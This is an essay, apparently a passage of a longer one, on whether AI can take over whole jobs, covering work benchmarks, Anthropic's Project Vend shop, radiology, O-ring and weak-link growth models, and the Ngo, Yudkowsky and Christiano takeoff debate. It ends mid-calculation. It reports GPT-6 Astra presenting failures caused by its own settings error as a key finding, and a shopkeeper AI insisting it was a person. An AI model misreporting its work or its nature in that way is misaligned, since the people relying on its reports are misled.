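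Telling acceptable work from unacceptable work is one of the supporting functions that AI failed at. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in a design program, and agents are still poor at operating such programs.

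Later models fixed some of the other failures. Their floor plans were more accurate, and their animations matched the voiceover better. Part of the improvement came from a second agent, which the Center added because agents tend to overrate their own work. It criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were still too crude for any jeweller to accept.

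The time horizon is a poor measure for this test. A model's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer, because models still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes. A horizon of 27 hours on software is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can do a one-hour job in another field.

OpenAI's GDPval also uses finished products, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, but it draws them from office and professional occupations. Artificial Analysis now runs a version that compares models with one another. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a model reads the reference files, browses the web, runs code and delivers a product for each of 220 tasks. Models receive Elo ratings, as in chess, on a scale anchored to human work. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard with 1866. A 100-point lead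 means winning about 64% of comparisons. Elo ratings are good for ranking models but don't measure how many of the products an employer could use without corrections.

All-or-nothing scoring comes closer to testing whether AI can do a whole job. In GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, experts wrote 1,275 criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis.

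AI can meet most of a task's requirements and still produce work that needs revision. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report Epoch's test of AI on its own work. The best models of October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an average task, but Epoch would have sent every task back for revision if an employee had handed it in. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It didn't notice its mistake and reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

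Epoch had to drop one task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Its staff still do the rest, which is a small-scale example of people filling the gaps AI leaves.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on freelance projects and GDPval, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can do a profession from end to end. Even a perfect score would not show that AI can find the client, agree on what to make and collect the files, because somebody has already done this before the task begins.

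### An AI shopkeeper

Running a business includes all of that. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the goods, set prices, dealt with suppliers and talked to customers over the office messaging system, while people stocked the shelves.

*Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the first phase, describes an AI shopkeeper that was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at making money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and let staff talk it into discounts, even though nearly all its customers were staff. For about a day, it also insisted it was a person who would deliver goods in a blue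 blazer.

The second phase, later that year, used newer models and better tools, including records of customers and of what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A second AI, acting as chief executive, was less successful because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. The shopkeeper also remained easy to persuade. It was ready to agree to a contract for future onions until a staff member pointed out that American law forbids it.

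Bookkeeping and price checks were thus fairly easy to fix, partly with ordinary software and procedures, but getting the models to resist a determined customer was harder. The models in both phases are now more than a year old, so their particular mistakes don't show the limits of current models. The experiment is still useful because it found failures that no test with a written brief could have found, such as the one involving onions, which nobody had thought to write a question about.

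### Radiology

Radiologists interpret medical images, and for ten years they have been the standard example of an occupation that AI was about to replace. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training them because programs would read images better than people within five years. A year later Stanford researchers published a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than a small panel of radiologists.

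Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. Yet in 2025, radiology training programmes in the United States offered a record 1,208 places, and radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, some 48% higher than in 2015.

Mousa gives several explanations. Most programs look for one or a few conditions, so replacing a radiologist's reading would take dozens of them. Programs often do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training images. Regulators and insurers make it hard to let a program report on its own. Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

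Radiology is the best case so far for the whole-task argument, but it is less clear-cut than people often suggest. The programs automated only parts of the core function, so the case cannot show what would happen if one system could read every kind of scan. Rules also protected the occupation, and a rule requiring a doctor's signature would keep radiologists employed even if their supporting functions turned out to be dispensable. The evidence also comes mostly from narrow tools, and general models have had little time to change the picture. Still, the case shows that employment can keep growing for years after AI surpasses humans at a well-known part of a job.

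### Effects on work so far

Many scientists can use general AI models without asking a regulator, so they have had time to adopt them. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The results are self-reported, and two of the three organisations belong to a company that sells AI, although such a company has little reason to invent a growing backlog.

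In the wider economy, direct job losses from AI are still small. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, *Fortune* reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on companies' stated reasons, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI.

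Online freelancing should show the effects earlier, since clients can stop buying without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings also became less predictive of who would get hired, while their hourly rate became more predictive. Clients seem to have become less willing to pay extra for skill.

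The study that found a 7% fall ends in March 2026, before the release of the models that reached automation rates of 15.8% and 41.3%. The fall is small compared with the 41.3% rate, but that doesn't show that clients have ignored what those models can do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a more recent study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. AI may complement freelancers in those projects. But OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and some freelancers could get larger projects while others get none.

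### Lasting gaps or closing ones

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work to last. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of a method from the development of products and their adoption, and argues that different things limit the speed of each. Organisations have to change how they work, and where mistakes are dangerous they must learn from experience how a system fails. One of the paper's examples is a program that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Higher scores on the developer's tests would not have revealed these failures, so Narayanan and Kapoor think faster progress on benchmarks does little to speed up adoption. They expect AI's full effects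 to take decades, with people increasingly supervising it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to decide. More importantly, an AI company does not need hospitals or banks to adopt its products before it automates its own research. If that research produces far more capable systems, those systems could close the remaining gaps themselves.

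The two sides later found that they disagreed more about AI's future than about its present. In a joint essay in late 2025, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, but not afterwards. They also agreed that models might saturate most existing benchmarks and still regularly fail at mundane tasks.

Results since then have favoured the AI Futures Project's view of AI's abilities. On the Remote Labor Index, which still uses its original 240 projects, the best score rose from six projects to about 99 in roughly a year. Nobody could have fixed that many failures in 23 fields one at a time, so the rise supports the view that general training improves many abilities together. The evidence on adoption has so far favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. Radiologists are still in demand, and few layoffs are attributed to AI.

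Forecasts remain far apart. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Naam, by contrast, found that OpenAI's horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Both can be right for now, since AI can speed up a laboratory while people choose the experiments and check the results.

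An AI could also meet the definition of a superhuman AI researcher while lacking more abilities than the name suggests. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is close to what Cotra calls parity, applied to one occupation. Models could reach that threshold while still being poor at designing evaluations, as long as they were good enough at everything else. The company would then still get better results by keeping some people to do what the models did badly.

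## What one missing part costs a job and an economy

An AI researcher that excelled at everything except designing evaluations might be worth nearly as much as a complete one, or very little, depending on how the parts of the work combine. If their values add up, a machine that lacks one of ten equally valuable parts loses a tenth of the total. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that in much production the values multiply together instead. If they do, the loss can be far larger.

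### Ten functions multiplied together

Kremer's O-ring theory takes its name from the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle launched in 1986 in record cold, and the seals turned brittle and leaked, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. It exploded, and the quality of all its other parts made no difference. Kremer wrote a firm's output as the product of its workers' outputs, and the same formula works for the functions within a job:

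output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one function. Suppose the pharmacy's staff do each of their ten functions correctly 99% of the time, and a prescription succeeds only if all ten go right. The success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the owner gives one function to a tool that is right 60% of the time, the rate falls to 0.99⁹ × 0.6, or about 55%. The average quality of the ten functions falls only from 99% to 95%, but the pharmacy gets almost half its prescriptions wrong.

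Under the formula, improving one part also adds more when the other parts are good. Improving the tool from 60% to 99% would raise this pharmacy's success rate by 36 percentage points. In a sloppy pharmacy, where the other nine functions go right only 80% of the time, the same improvement would add about five points. The economist David Autor applied this idea to automation in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

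Pure multiplication is too harsh for most workplaces because it treats every failure as if it ruined the whole job, when a late stock order only annoys one customer. It also leaves out people correcting each other's mistakes. If the staff caught nine in ten of the tool's errors, the tool would in effect be right 96% of the time, and the pharmacy's success rate would recover to 88%. Real jobs fall between adding and multiplying, and are closer to multiplying where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

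### What workers do with the time they save

A worker who hands one function to a machine has more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) added this effect to Kremer's model in *O-Ring Automation*, and Imas explains how the model works in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The qualities of a job's n functions multiply, as before. The quality of a function that a person performs is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the person's productivity, and the hours must add up to a fixed working day. A machine delivers a fixed quality θ for a fixed rent and takes none of the worker's time.

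Take a job with ten functions and a worker who spends one hour on each, with quality 1 throughout. Output is 1. A machine of quality 1 then takes over one function, and the worker spreads ten hours over nine functions. Each improves to 1.11, and output rises to 1.11⁹, or about 2.6. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It is strong enough to make up for a fairly bad machine. If q is the worker's original quality and machines take k of the n functions, output rises whenever

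θ > q × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

A machine that takes over one function in ten raises output if it performs that function more than about 39% as well as the person it replaces.

This result differs from the pharmacy example, where a tool that was right 60% of the time ruined the business, because quality in Gans and Goldfarb's model has no ceiling. Twice the time always gives twice the quality. In the pharmacy, no function can succeed more than 100% of the time, so even if the staff did their nine functions perfectly, the overall success rate would be 60%. The focus mechanism should matter most in work where there is always a better answer to find, such as research or design, and least where the goal is to avoid mistakes.

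Where it does matter, pay can rise under partial automation. The worker in the example produces more than twice as much as before, so firms will compete for such workers. Whether firms want as many of them depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose pharmacists become twice as productive, prices fall accordingly, and people fill 10% more prescriptions. The pharmacies then need only 55% as many pharmacists. Demand is unlikely to grow much in this trade, because people don't take twice as much blood pressure medicine when its price halves. More programmers could keep their jobs if customers bought far more software when it became cheaper.

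Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the popular indices of "exposure" to AI overstate displacement when functions depend on each other. In the best-known index, which Imas describes, language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. The index typically counts a task as affected if AI could help a person do it in half the time. Its authors warned against mistaking these figures for the share of jobs that will disappear.

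The same model explains why firms may automate several functions at once. In the example of the worker with ten functions, if each machine of quality 1 rents for 7 times the value of the original output, no number of machines is worth renting. Even six, the best number, would raise output from 1 to 39 but cost 42. If the rent falls to 6, six machines add 38 and cost 36, so the firm rents six. One machine alone would still lose money, since it adds only 1.6. A small fall in price therefore moves the firm from automating nothing to automating most of the job. Whether such decisions cause a jump across a whole economy depends on how many firms make them at around the same time. The model exaggerates the gains because it puts no ceiling on quality, but automating functions together requires only the weaker condition that each machine makes the next one more worthwhile.

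The last few functions are different. A worker with one function left spends all ten hours on it and does it ten times as well as before, so handing it to a machine of quality 1 would cut output by 90%, but the firm would no longer have to pay the worker. Imas points out that this saving makes jobs with few functions more vulnerable than jobs with many. If automating a function costs $10 million, a firm has much more reason to spend it when that function is the worker's last than when nineteen others remain. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight distinct things to do. The economist Charles Jones makes the same contrast between Uber drivers and radiologists in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

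### Steps that AI does in a row

The order of the functions has not mattered so far, but Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that it can, because somebody usually has to check what AI produces. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist may check each result, or let AI pass its work from one step to the next and check only the report. Demirer and colleagues call the second arrangement a chain.

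Suppose AI gets each step right 90% of the time, a check takes 30 minutes no matter how many steps it covers, and AI starts again after a failed check. Checking one step then takes about 33 minutes on average (30/0.9), so checking three steps separately takes 100 minutes. AI gets all three steps right 73% of the time (0.9³), so checking them together at the end takes about 41 minutes on average (30/0.73).

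AI can also take over a step that a person does better if that step is added to a chain. Suppose the data scientist could find the data by hand in 20 minutes, while checking AI's attempt at that step alone would take 33. If AI already does the analysis and the report as a chain, adding the data search raises the average checking time from 37 minutes to 41. Those four extra minutes are fewer than the 20 needed to do the search by hand, so AI gets the step, even though the person would have kept it if it had stood alone. This weakens an assumption behind the whole-task argument, that people will keep whatever machines do worse.

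Chains also produce thresholds. If each check still takes 30 minutes, checking three steps separately is quicker than chaining them when AI gets fewer than 58% of steps right. Above 58%, chaining is quicker, so the firm stops checking two of the three results, even if AI has improved by only a percentage point. Demirer and colleagues expect long periods in which better AI changes little, followed by abrupt reorganisations.

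How much a firm gains from AI depends on where in a job the steps AI can do are. An earlier version of the paper compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's background research, slides and examples form one block of preparation, which AI can do as a chain. A tutor needs the same material in small pieces, between questions to a student who has misunderstood something. Even if AI could do the same share of steps in both jobs, it would be much more useful to the lecturer.

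Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas on records of which tasks people give to AI. AI does consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. People are also more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when AI does the neighbouring steps, and they give it a smaller share of the suitable steps when those are scattered through a workflow. Some of this clustering could occur because neighbouring steps tend to be similar, though comparing similar steps in different workflows partly addresses this. Another weakness is that the US occupational database doesn't record the order of steps, so the researchers had a language model supply it. They found the same patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had written down.

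The calculation assumes that the person at the end of a chain can spot a bad result. When GPT-6 Astra reported its own botched settings to Epoch AI as a key finding, the finished document presumably looked fine, so someone who checked only the last step would have needed another reason to ask about the second step.

### Which functions the machines take

Pharmacy schools advertise a future in which machines type, count, label, reorder and answer the phone, while pharmacists only judge whether medicines suit patients. That job is good for the pharmacists who have it, but fewer of them may be needed, even though machines do none of the judging. If each pharmacist used to spend three hours of an eight-hour day on these judgements, three pharmacists judging full time can do what used to take eight. Unless patients need more judgements, the other five are no longer necessary.

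In the opposite case, where pharmacy staff only fill the gaps AI leaves, the owner may need as many people as before but has no reason to pay for staff with pharmacy degrees.

David Autor and the innovation researcher Neil Thompson studied this difference in 2025, using about four decades of data on American occupations. Their leading example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work from both, so an index of exposure would have treated them alike. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as routine bookkeeping, and kept the ones that required judgement. Fewer people could do the work that was left, so their numbers fell and their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required expertise. Since almost anyone could now do the job, more people did it, for lower pay.

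Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across occupations, using the wording of official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task required. Automation that removed the inexpert tasks raised wages and reduced employment, and automation that removed the expert ones did the reverse. AI can therefore help some workers in a job and hurt others. The accounting clerks who stayed benefited from the change, unlike those who had to leave.

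Hanson and Keller Scholl collected 1,505 expert reports on 832 kinds of job, from 1999 to 2019. Jobs that became more automated over those 20 years showed no particular change in pay or employment. They concluded that workers had little to fear even if an automation revolution came.

That conclusion goes further than the data. The average would also be zero if automation affected some jobs as it did accounting clerks and others as it did inventory clerks, and the effects cancelled out. The ratings also cover only occupations that still existed when they were rated, and they end before language models were very useful. They are good evidence that two decades of ordinary automation, in which machines took over a few functions at a time, did not generally displace people from their occupations. We can learn little from them about a machine that can do nearly all the functions in a job.

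### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use what they call a weak-link model to work out how much better off everyone in a whole economy would be if machines could do some kinds of work without limit while the other kinds stayed as they are. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, and firms respond by using about 5% more of it relative to human work, the elasticity is about one half. An elasticity of zero means firms use the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while an infinite elasticity means they can replace either one entirely with the other.

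Jones and Tonetti combine the outputs of all the economy's tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (a₁Y₁^e + a₂Y₂^e + …)^(1/e), where e = (σ − 1)/σ

The a's measure how important each task is. When σ is below 1, e is negative, which makes every task a weak link. If any one task produces nothing, the economy produces nothing, however much the other tasks produce.

The gain from unlimited output of some tasks takes three steps to derive. Under competition, the share of spending that goes to task j is aⱼ(Yⱼ/Y)^e, and all the shares add up to 1. Let s be the combined share of the tasks that machines will do without limit. The other tasks then contribute (1 − s) × Y^e to the sum inside the brackets. As the output of the automated tasks grows towards infinity, their own contribution shrinks to zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost nothing. What remains is

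(new output)^e = (1 − s) × (old output)^e

and therefore

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of one half, the outer exponent is 1, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Unlimited output of half the economy would double the total. Unlimited output of 99% would multiply it a hundredfold, and most of that increase comes at the end, since going from 98% to 99% raises the multiple from 50 to 100.

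| Share of the economy in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The table gives output as a multiple of its old level, which depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and suppose that machines do half of all paid work, or a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output then rises by less than a fifth. In Jones's published version of the argument, as Conversable Economist reports it, machines replace all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Output rises by 19%, which matches a σ of 0.2.

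The evidence for a low elasticity is reasonable but indirect. The elasticity between capital and labour averages 0.3 in one survey of many studies, and two recent estimates fall between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ, because firms also respond to prices by automating more tasks. Spending on computers gives more vivid evidence of a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

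That history is about computers that could do only certain tasks, and it shows that far more calculation does little for an economy that still needs people to drive, teach and fill in forms. AI differs from earlier computers in the range of tasks it can do, which changes s in the formula instead of σ. Someone who expects AI to take over 99% of the economy's tasks can accept Jones and Tonetti's whole argument about weak links and still expect enormous growth.

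The model can also put a price on a missing part. At an elasticity of one half, if the output of a task with share s changes to x times its old level and nothing else adjusts, total output changes by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/x)

For a task worth 2% of the economy, an infinite x raises total output by 2%. If x is one tenth, output falls by 15%, and if x is one hundredth, it falls by two thirds. In practice people would leave other work to do the scarce task, which would limit the damage. But if machines ran everything except one small essential task, and nobody was left who could do it, the loss could be far larger than what that task had ever cost. This is why people who can do the last tasks machines can't could be so valuable, and why Jones thinks weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its dangers.

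### How quickly the weak links disappear

To turn this into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

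Jones and Tonetti combined this with official productivity data and found that machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came after a task had been automated. A firm switches a task to machines when the costs are about equal, so the switch itself gains almost nothing, but the machine then keeps getting better and the person would not have. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Their estimates have varied, and in February 2026 they put automation's contribution to past growth at around half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

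They then used the model to project growth. In the model, automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines, which automate more tasks, including the tasks of finding ideas. In one version, machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business. Annual growth rises from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Real income can't be infinite, so by then the model no longer describes a real economy. In Jones's newer slides, from May 2026, growth in the fast version is 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

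Jones and Tonetti treat the two versions as extremes. The fast one overstates growth from the start, putting it at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend. It is mainly useful for showing that weak links slow growth even under generous assumptions.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow scenario, however, growth rates in the two cases would be too similar to tell apart for about 75 years, which is most of the time it takes to reach full automation.

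Between those two cases is one in which the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero. Jones and Tonetti derive a rough test for whether growth then explodes:

Φ ≈ (people's annual improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles down if it is below. With people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and initial growth of 3%, Φ is almost exactly 1. An automation rate of 1.8% would put Φ just above 1. With the computer industry's rate of about 4%, Φ is 2.

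The long-run forecast therefore depends on the automation rate, which came from ChatGPT. If the true rate were half the estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results, and in March they still described the numbers as preliminary. The conclusion that growth accelerates slowly at first is more reliable than any particular date, because it follows from the low elasticity.

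### The assumed pace and the fixed list

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that the past is a good guide to how quickly s will grow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey complains that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that an economist could have written it ten years earlier. He was responding to the January version, which projected output only 4% higher by 2040 and did not yet include the fast case.

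In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey objects that a task holding up the whole economy would attract a great deal of money and talent. He would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could improve itself without waiting for the whole economy to grow. And he doubts that research productivity will stay the same once AI can search and recombine everything scientists have written.

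Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers firms could increase by investing, to the people and machines in the model. This would change less than it seems to, because a digital worker that can do a task has the same effect in the equations as a machine that can do it, and the model already lets machines accumulate. The effect would depend on how many tasks digital workers can do, which is again a question of the pace of automation. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The fast case in the March version partly addresses his complaint about the pace, but it still doesn't include research directed at bottlenecks.

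Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this by about 2030, whereas the slow version of the model implies the 2040s or later. On this view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer between tasks. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the consequences.

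Recent results support part of this. The share of Remote Labor Index projects that the best AI systems could complete rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. At an automation rate of 1.7% a year, that increase would have taken about 30 years. But the index measures what AI can do in a test, while the 1.7% refers to work that machines actually took over. All the projects are also done on a computer, whereas the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to last include rewiring an old building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. There is much less evidence for the forecast about robots than for the one about software.

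The blogger also argues that weak links will still exist after 2030, in energy for example, but will mostly not be human. This matters more for displacement than for growth. An economy short of electricity can grow slowly without needing more workers, so slow growth would not show that people still had an important role. In an economy like Restrepo's, people could keep their wages and still become a negligible part of it.

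*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree less about how quickly AI will progress than about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so more benchmark results will not settle their main disagreement.

The other objection is that Jones and Tonetti assume production always requires the same tasks. They don't add new ones because, when production depends on its weak links, an extra essential task would be one more thing to go wrong and could reduce output. Instead they let people invent new ways of doing the old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. This approach handles a lot of technical change quite well.

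It assumes that somebody or something must always do every task on the list. The measurement method builds in this assumption, because ChatGPT was told to list essential tasks that people in the industry did both in 1950 and today. This excludes any task that firms stopped doing in the meantime, so the list can't show how often a seemingly essential task turned out to be dispensable. Bayesian Investor briefly raises the possibility that some tasks are dispensable, remarking that the ones machines still can't do won't be needed for "expanding Elon Musk's empire".

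All these models measure output. In their equations, a pharmacy produces the same amount whether its owner, its staff or an AI system decides its purpose. If machines can do unlimited amounts of a group of tasks worth 2% of the economy, output rises by 2%, but neither figure measures how much control those tasks would give to whoever did them.

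## Whether people filling the gaps make the change gradual

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people do every task that machines can't do yet, which is partly why growth picks up so slowly. Ngo had argued against sudden change from the same assumption in an online discussion with Yudkowsky, held in 2021 and published in 2022. Yudkowsky accepted most of the assumption but concluded from it that the economy would give little warning.

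### One premise and two conclusions

A threshold is a level of ability at which the effects of something change abruptly. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that human history contains at least one, the point at which our ancestors began to accumulate inventions culturally. Yudkowsky thinks complicated systems usually contain thresholds somewhere, and that people imagine AI's history will be smooth only because they don't know it yet.

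Ngo replied that AI will arrive in a world that already has people in it. Suppose a program can do six of the pharmacy's ten functions. The staff do the other four, so the owner benefits from the six straight away. When the program learns a seventh, the owner gains only the difference between its work and the staff's, so no single ability turns a useless program into one that can run the pharmacy. Ngo thought culture had such a sharp effect on early humans because they had no such help. They would have developed more gradually, he thought, if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

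Yudkowsky accepted this for the years before general AI, when machines would not yet do wholly new things that require many different abilities. Industries where people did most of the work and a machine did one thing would be profitable, and their owners would take the money and "not be more ambitious than that". He found this lack of ambition hard to understand, but he thought most rich people and chief executives preferred not to disrupt things.

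This is why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it could do without human economies. As long as every industry relies mostly on people, they limit how much it can produce. That limit disappears when a system no longer needs them, and output figures from the preceding years don't show how close that moment is. Ngo's argument is a reason to expect limited steps within an economy that people run, but it doesn't cover what happens when a system stops depending on that economy.

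Ngo then looked for a prediction they disagreed about. He asked about people at the tenth percentile of intelligence, who have whatever makes humans general but are very unlikely to advance science. If AI could become better at research than these people without being general, but had to be general to match good scientists, then the limit of non-general AI would have to fall in the fairly narrow gap between the two groups. Yudkowsky answered that non-general AI would probably remain worse at research than even the tenth-percentile people. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, wrote fluent sentences about economics, but he thought this had about as much to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic does.

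That prediction has held up poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 has solved open problems in black hole physics, but its ordinary office work falls short of what Epoch AI would accept from an employee. If such a model counts as general, general AI can exist for a while without bypassing anything; if not, AI can do serious science without being general. Either way, people can work for some time alongside machines that are better scientists than most of them. Yudkowsky's economic prediction has held up better, because AI has so far had little visible effect on world economic growth.

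### Christiano's case for earlier effects

Paul Christiano made the fullest case for gradual change in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in an exchange the two published in 2021. Christiano's test of a slow takeoff is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest growth the world economy has had. So even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval, and Christiano's point is that AI would have large effects sooner.

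He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. By the time the more powerful system arrived, the world would be in turmoil, and the system's owner would have a much smaller advantage than in the usual story of a sudden takeover.

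The prospect of profit makes it more likely that someone builds the weaker system. Christiano argues that if it is worth raising some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, and to collect six months of huge profits. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, he added that valuable technology nearly always takes a lot of work, and that bigger rewards attract more people to do it. A field as crowded as machine learning should therefore have few discoveries left that take little work but have enormous effects.

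Ngo's argument requires half-capable systems to exist before people can make them useful, and Christiano explains why they should exist and why someone should be selling them. He also addresses the example of our ancestors. He says chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because evolution did not select for usefulness. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more steadily in AI than it did in apes.

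Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will usually come first but denies that it will have nearly as much effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost the same pile of material and produced very little. What matters in a reactor is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. Starting with a million neutrons, after 10,000 rounds one would have

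1,000,000 × 0.999^10,000 ≈ 45

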